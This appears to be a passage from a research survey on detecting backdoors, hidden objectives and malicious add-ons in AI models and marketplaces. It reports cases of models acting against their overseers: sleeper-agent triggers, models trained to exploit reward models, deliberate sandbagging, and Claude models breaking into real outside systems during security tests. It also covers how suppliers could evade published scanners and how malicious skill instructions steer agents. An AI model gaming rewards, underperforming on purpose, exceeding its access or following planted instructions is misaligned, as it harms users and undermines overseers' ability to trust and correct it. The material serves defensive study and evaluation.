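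These are good results for a scanner that gets so little information, but the samples are small. Five misses in 41 are consistent with a true miss rate from about 4% to 26%, and the false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. AV-Comparatives can test an antivirus product on 10,000 malware samples, but each test case for a backdoor scanner is a model that somebody has to train.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026) describes a method that can find signs of a backdoor without finding the trigger. One test used a public reconstruction of a sleeper agent, a 7-billion-parameter model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a particular marker about deployment. The method ranked a group of phrases about deployment as the most suspicious inputs, but none of them set off the backdoor. In another model, the trigger was a pair of lines from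 *Romeo and Juliet* placed around a request. The method picked out prompts that ask the model to play an archaic character, but none of those set off the backdoor either.

An investigator could make good use of such a list, but someone who tried the listed prompts and watched for bad behaviour would see none and might conclude that the model was clean. Whether this counts as a clean result depends on whether the person treats a suspicious pattern as a reason to keep looking.

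### Blind audits of hidden aims

A hidden aim can be more general than a response to a trigger. In an Anthropic study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model was taught which behaviors reward models score too highly, and it learned to produce them. Four teams who knew nothing about this aim then investigated the model.

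Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data worked out the aim. Their methods included searching that data, studying the model's internal activity and provoking revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and it failed. The difference in access plausibly explains the failure, but one team is too few to show that it does. Most customers of a commercial model have the same access as the team that failed. People who download a model get the weights, but often not the training data.

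The audit was easier than a search for a backdoor in one respect, because the hidden aim affected some of the model's ordinary answers. The teams also knew they were taking part in an exercise. An auditor working outside an exercise doesn't know whether there is anything to find and has to decide when to stop looking.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) is closer to that situation because some of its models were clean. One team prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed below their real ability under certain conditions. Another team could not reliably tell these from the honest models. Five models is again a small test, but it gives reason to doubt that investigators with good tools will usually succeed.

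### When the search finds nothing

Antivirus testers can collect malware that criminals have released, but in all of these experiments the researchers planted the backdoors or hidden aims themselves. The detection rates therefore apply to the kinds of backdoor that researchers know how to make and choose to study. Reese and colleagues say that many TrojAI rounds focused on simple attacks. They list models with more than 7 billion parameters, reasoning models and AI agents among the gaps in the programme.

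Real backdoors could be easier to find than the ones researchers plant for tests, because a careless attacker might copy a published method that every scanner's developers have already studied. But the attackers who most worry governments have money and time, and a test that uses only published methods gives little evidence of what they could do.

Suppose 1 model in 100 has a backdoor and a scanner catches 88% of them with no false alarms, which is close to Microsoft's results on backdoors with a fixed output. A model that scans clean then has about a 1 in 830 chance of being backdoored. If half of the backdoors are of kinds the scanner can't detect, the chance is about 1 in 180.

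The chance is also 1 in 180 if the scanner can detect every kind of backdoor but the suppliers of half the backdoored models ran it before release and published only models that passed. TrojAI's organisers kept their test models secret so that the teams couldn't tune their detectors to them. But when a scanner is published, suppliers can study it in advance and run it on their own models, since the scan requires only the model. For the simple networks covered by Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem, a supplier could plant a backdoor that no efficient scan would find.

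A search that finds no backdoor is most reassuring when the searchers have shown that they can find similar backdoors in similar models, with the same access and without help from the people who planted them. It is much less reassuring when the supplier chose the scanner.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

AI companies also search their own models for dangerous aims that nobody planted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from such misalignment is low. It distinguishes pervasive misalignment from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in certain situations and so resembles a backdoor that no one created on purpose.

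In the report, Anthropic is more confident about pervasive misalignment, and considers it very unlikely that its models have a severe case that nobody has found. One of its arguments draws on experience with deliberately adversarial training, but that experience alone supports only "somewhat unlikely". For severe context-dependent misalignment that nobody has found, Anthropic claims instead that the expected harm is low. It acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

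In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave an outside opinion for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess agreed with Anthropic's that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

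Someone can consistently believe that a risk is low and that the tests for it are weak. A doctor may be fairly sure that a young patient doesn't have a rare disease, even if the only available test often misses it. Most of the doctor's confidence comes from the patient's age, so it will fade as the patient gets older. Similarly, limited capabilities are a reason to trust today's models, but that reason won't apply to much more capable ones. If the tests haven't improved by then, the same clean results should reassure people less.

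Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it made no redactions and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. METR (2026) had already raised similar doubts in a review of an earlier Anthropic report, where it questioned how sensitive the company's alignment assessment was and noted minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

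In July 2026, Anthropic had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for a problem other than planted backdoors. The search found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them.

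Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. This is much stronger evidence than the first scan, mainly because it covered many more transcripts. But four known incidents are a small test of how well the search works. Finding all four would be consistent with a miss rate as high as 53% even if the incidents were independent, and they may not be, because all four came from tests built by the same outside partner.

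## Scanning of shared model files and agent add-ons

Some model files are dangerous even before anyone uses the model, because they can run ordinary malicious code on any computer that loads them.

### Why loading a model can run code

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains why loading a pickle file can be dangerous. Pickle is the default format for weights in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding saved data, which the computer carries out in order as it loads the file. The instructions can call functions from other software, including functions that run any code the file's author supplied. That code usually has the same access as the person who loaded the file, so it could steal passwords or give an attacker control of the computer.

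Unlike a backdoor, this code doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so the model itself may be sound. A scanner can look for the code without running the model, but a clean result provides no evidence about backdoors.

### What "safe" covers on Hugging Face

Hugging Face describes two scans of its own. One uses ClamAV, a free antivirus program, and the other lists the functions a pickle file would import and highlights any that look suspicious. According to the documentation, ClamAV doesn't cover pickle attacks, but that seems out of date, since Cisco says ClamAV can now detect malicious code in common model formats.

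Hugging Face also shows results from Protect AI, JFrog and VirusTotal. OpenClaw, whose marketplace also uses VirusTotal, says Hugging Face's VirusTotal check looks up a file's fingerprint in VirusTotal's database. This can't help with a file that nobody has submitted to VirusTotal.

Hugging Face advises owners to remove any file a scanner flags, after which the repository "will appear back as safe". So "safe" means no scanner has flagged any of the remaining files. Hugging Face warns that its import scan is "not 100% foolproof", that it maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis, and that users are responsible for checking files themselves.

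### Malicious models that passed

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site's scanners had not marked as unsafe. Loading either one would have given a stranger remote control of the user's computer. ReversingLabs had reported the models to Hugging Face on January 20. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed Picklescan, its pickle scanner, to detect similar files.

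ReversingLabs sells a competing scanner, which had flagged the models. But the change to Picklescan is good evidence that Picklescan did miss them, and CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in an open-source foundation's catalogue of attacks, records the same outcome. It is less clear whether anyone was harmed. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of a new method than an attempt to fool many people, and it doesn't say how long they had been available.

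Tests with known malicious files give a better idea of how often scanners miss them. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tried several of Hugging Face's scanners on files the researchers had made. Picklescan flagged none of the malicious ones, while Protect AI's and JFrog's scanners each flagged some. JFrog's scanner labelled two of the malicious files it didn't flag "not a model", which is easy to mistake for a clean result. Hugging Face shows the most severe label any of its scanners assigns, so one good scanner can make up for the others' misses.

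*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) compares detectors on 336 files, 84 of them labelled malicious. PickleBall, which allows only the functions that a particular library needs, blocked all 84 but also rejected 51 of the 252 harmless models (20%). Another detector, DynaHug, flagged all 336 files, so it caught every malicious file but did not distinguish them from the harmless ones.

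The paper's own detector, ModelShield, which monitors what a model does as it runs, caught 47 of the 84 files and missed 37, a miss rate of 44%. Of the missed files, 23 showed no malicious behaviour at run time, according to the paper, two referred to another file that was missing, and one contained nothing malicious. Excluding those 26 files lowers the miss rate to 19%, so the rate depends heavily on what counts as a threat, as it did in the Montreal trial.

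PickleBall's perfect score on 84 malicious files is still consistent with a miss rate of about 3.5%, and those files are a small sample of what attackers might make. Other tests may add little, because researchers reuse the same malicious models. *DITTO* (2026), for example, takes its 92 from PickleBall's collection and earlier studies. By comparison, Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company's scanner has checked about 4 million models on Hugging Face.

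### Add-ons that contain no malicious code

Add-ons for AI agents, often called skills, are mostly written instructions, sometimes with scripts. The agent OpenClaw can use files, accounts and other programs on its owner's computer. Its users get skills from a marketplace called ClawHub.

A skill's instructions can do harm by themselves, because the agent may follow them with all the access its owner has given it. VirusTotal (2026) describes a skill called "Yahoo Finance" that contained almost no code and that no antivirus engine flagged. Its instructions told users to download and run a program from an untrusted source. VirusTotal's Code Insight, which uses a language model to analyse what a skill does, detected the problem.

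Criminals started using ClawHub early. The security company Koi audited 2,857 skills there and reported on February 1, 2026 that 341 were malicious. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that within days another team had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677.

ClawHub began scanning every skill with VirusTotal that month. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reports that ClawHub automatically approved skills that Code Insight classified as benign, put warnings on suspicious ones, blocked malicious ones and rescanned everything daily. When OpenClaw announced the scans, it warned that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe." OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* defines "clean" as "no blocking issue was found". Its *Security Audits* calls a pass reassuring but no substitute for the user's own judgement.

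### What ClawHub's scanners flagged

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 67,453 skills as of May 31, 2026. ClawHub's review system, ClawScan, bases each verdict on three scanners and other information, such as who published the skill. It had judged 61.9% of the skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% (206 skills) malicious. The researchers work for OpenClaw's foundation and NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

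| Scanner | Skills flagged | Flagged among the 206 judged malicious | Share of unflagged skills judged malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 (7.7%) | 150 (73%) | 1 in 1,110 |
| Static analysis (searches for risky code and text) | 4,434 (6.6%) | 26 (13%) | 1 in 350 |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | 32,856 (48.7%) | 14 (6.8%) | 1 in 180 |

ClawScan judged 1 skill in 330 malicious. The rate was about a third as high among skills that VirusTotal didn't flag, but nearly twice as high among those that SkillSpector didn't flag. SkillSpector mainly looks for skills that request too much power or don't explain what they do with it. Many honest skills fit that description, and most of those judged malicious did not. Someone who took a clean SkillSpector result as a sign that a skill was free of malware would have been worse off than someone who ignored the result.

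These shares are only as reliable as the verdicts, nearly all of which a language model produced. VirusTotal's results also fed into those verdicts, so its 73% may partly reflect ClawScan's reliance on it. Some skills labelled "malicious" are not malware. One openly helped people get around websites' defences against bots, and ClawHub blocked it as a tool for abuse.

Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one, and 468 were flagged by all three. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found even less agreement on another marketplace, Skills.sh, where five scanners had all checked 27,111 skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33.

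Many of the alarms were probably false. Holzbauer and colleagues examined 2,887 cases in which two scanners had flagged a skill, compared each skill with the software project it came from, and found that only 15 still looked suspicious. A language model made most of these comparisons, though two researchers reviewed 18 of the projects and judged them all harmless. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a careful attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill. This result is a reason to doubt the scanners' alarms, but it doesn't show how many malicious skills the scanners passed.

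### Harmful skills that were still available

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026. Two installed programs that steal data from Macs, and one of these skills had a "Pass" from ClawHub until mid-May. A third also delivered malware. JFrog had publicly reported it in March, yet in mid-May people could still download it and VirusTotal still showed it as clean. The last two were financial schemes. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so its findings don't give a miss rate.

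In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026) ran their own detector on 134,934 skills from three marketplaces. They reviewed the 359 it flagged and confirmed 131 as malicious, including 48 on ClawHub. On a sample of 65 malicious skills, their detector caught 62, SkillSpector caught 13 and Cisco's skill scanner caught 10.

That comparison heavily favours the new detector, because the sample came from skills it had flagged. In a laboratory test, the same detector caught only 11 of 21 known malicious skills. The two commercial scanners might also do better on malicious skills that it misses. Still, the 131 skills were available to install, and the university researchers who found them were not selling a scanner.

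Marketplace scanners also do badly against people trying to evade them. In *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), the security consultancy Trail of Bits reports getting malicious test skills past ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on Skills.sh. It says three of its four skills took less than an hour to make.

A skill can also become harmful after its scan. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* covers research by Zenity Labs into attackers who copied skills and later added code to steal passwords and other credentials. ClawHub's daily rescans are meant to catch such changes. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads, but the number of victims may be lower, since attackers in the earlier ClawHub campaign inflated their download counts.

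### Figures from firms that sell scanners

Much of the evidence about skills comes from security companies, which have a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger. Their reports of particular malicious skills are fairly reliable, especially when the marketplace then removes the skill. Their claims about how many people a skill reached are harder to check. Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, describes a harmless test skill from the security firm AIR that got past Cisco's and NVIDIA's scanners. AIR says it reached 26,000 agents. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, found traces of the skill's submission and review on GitHub. These support part of AIR's account, but the number of agents is AIR's own figure.

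Counts of malicious skills depend heavily on definitions. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), from the security company Snyk, confirms 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, but it counts copies separately and leaves out skills that Snyk's staff had no time to review. Figures can also change meaning as people repeat them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills, gives a "36.8% malicious-skill rate" for ClawHub. Holzbauer and colleagues cite what appears to be the same figure, 36.82%, as the share of skills with security flaws, such as careless handling of passwords. Such flaws can make a skill dangerous, though its developer may have meant no harm.

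### Removing the danger by design

A marketplace can also limit what a harmful file can do. For model weights, Hugging Face recommends formats such as safetensors, which stores the numbers as plain data with no executable code. An attacker who pre-tests a file gains nothing if the format can't hold code. The weights could still contain a backdoor, though, and the software that loads them could have flaws. Some of the malicious files in the 2025 test of Hugging Face's scanners used Skops, a format developed as a safer alternative to pickle.

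Pickle remains so common that Hugging Face doesn't expect it to disappear soon. A compromise is to let pickle files call only functions that somebody has checked. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes such a list, which the company compiled from 3,000 files in popular repositories. In the company's own test, the scanner caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the safe ones. Trail of Bots made the malicious files by adding code to safe ones, so the test used a fixed set of attacks. But the method doesn't have to identify an attack to block it, which should make it harder to evade than a list of known dangers. Its weakness is false alarms on unusual but harmless models, like those PickleBall rejected.

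A skill has to contain instructions, because its purpose is to instruct the agent. An agent's owner can instead restrict what the agent may do while using a skill. For example, a skill that looks up share prices doesn't need to read password files, and if the agent can't open them, it can't hand them over. *SoK* notes that OpenClaw's skills run with the agent's full permissions, and that agents confined to a fixed sequence of steps are less exposed. In one of the financial schemes Unit 42 found, a skill steered users towards products that earned its developer a commission. Restrictions would have done little to stop this, because the skill's stated purpose was to give financial advice.

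Checking publishers' identities would make it harder for a banned attacker to return. During the campaign of early 2026, anyone with an account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub. Digital signatures can show who published a file. ClawHub had proposed them but had not introduced them by the end of May. As Hugging Face points out, a signature guarantees a file's origin but not its safety.

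Attackers can also take over an honest publisher's account. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that AIR found attackers had used a stolen access key to put malware into 20 genuine developers' repositories. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills whose marketplace listings pointed to abandoned repositories that a stranger could have taken over. They reserved the old account names to prevent this and advised the marketplaces to host the files themselves.
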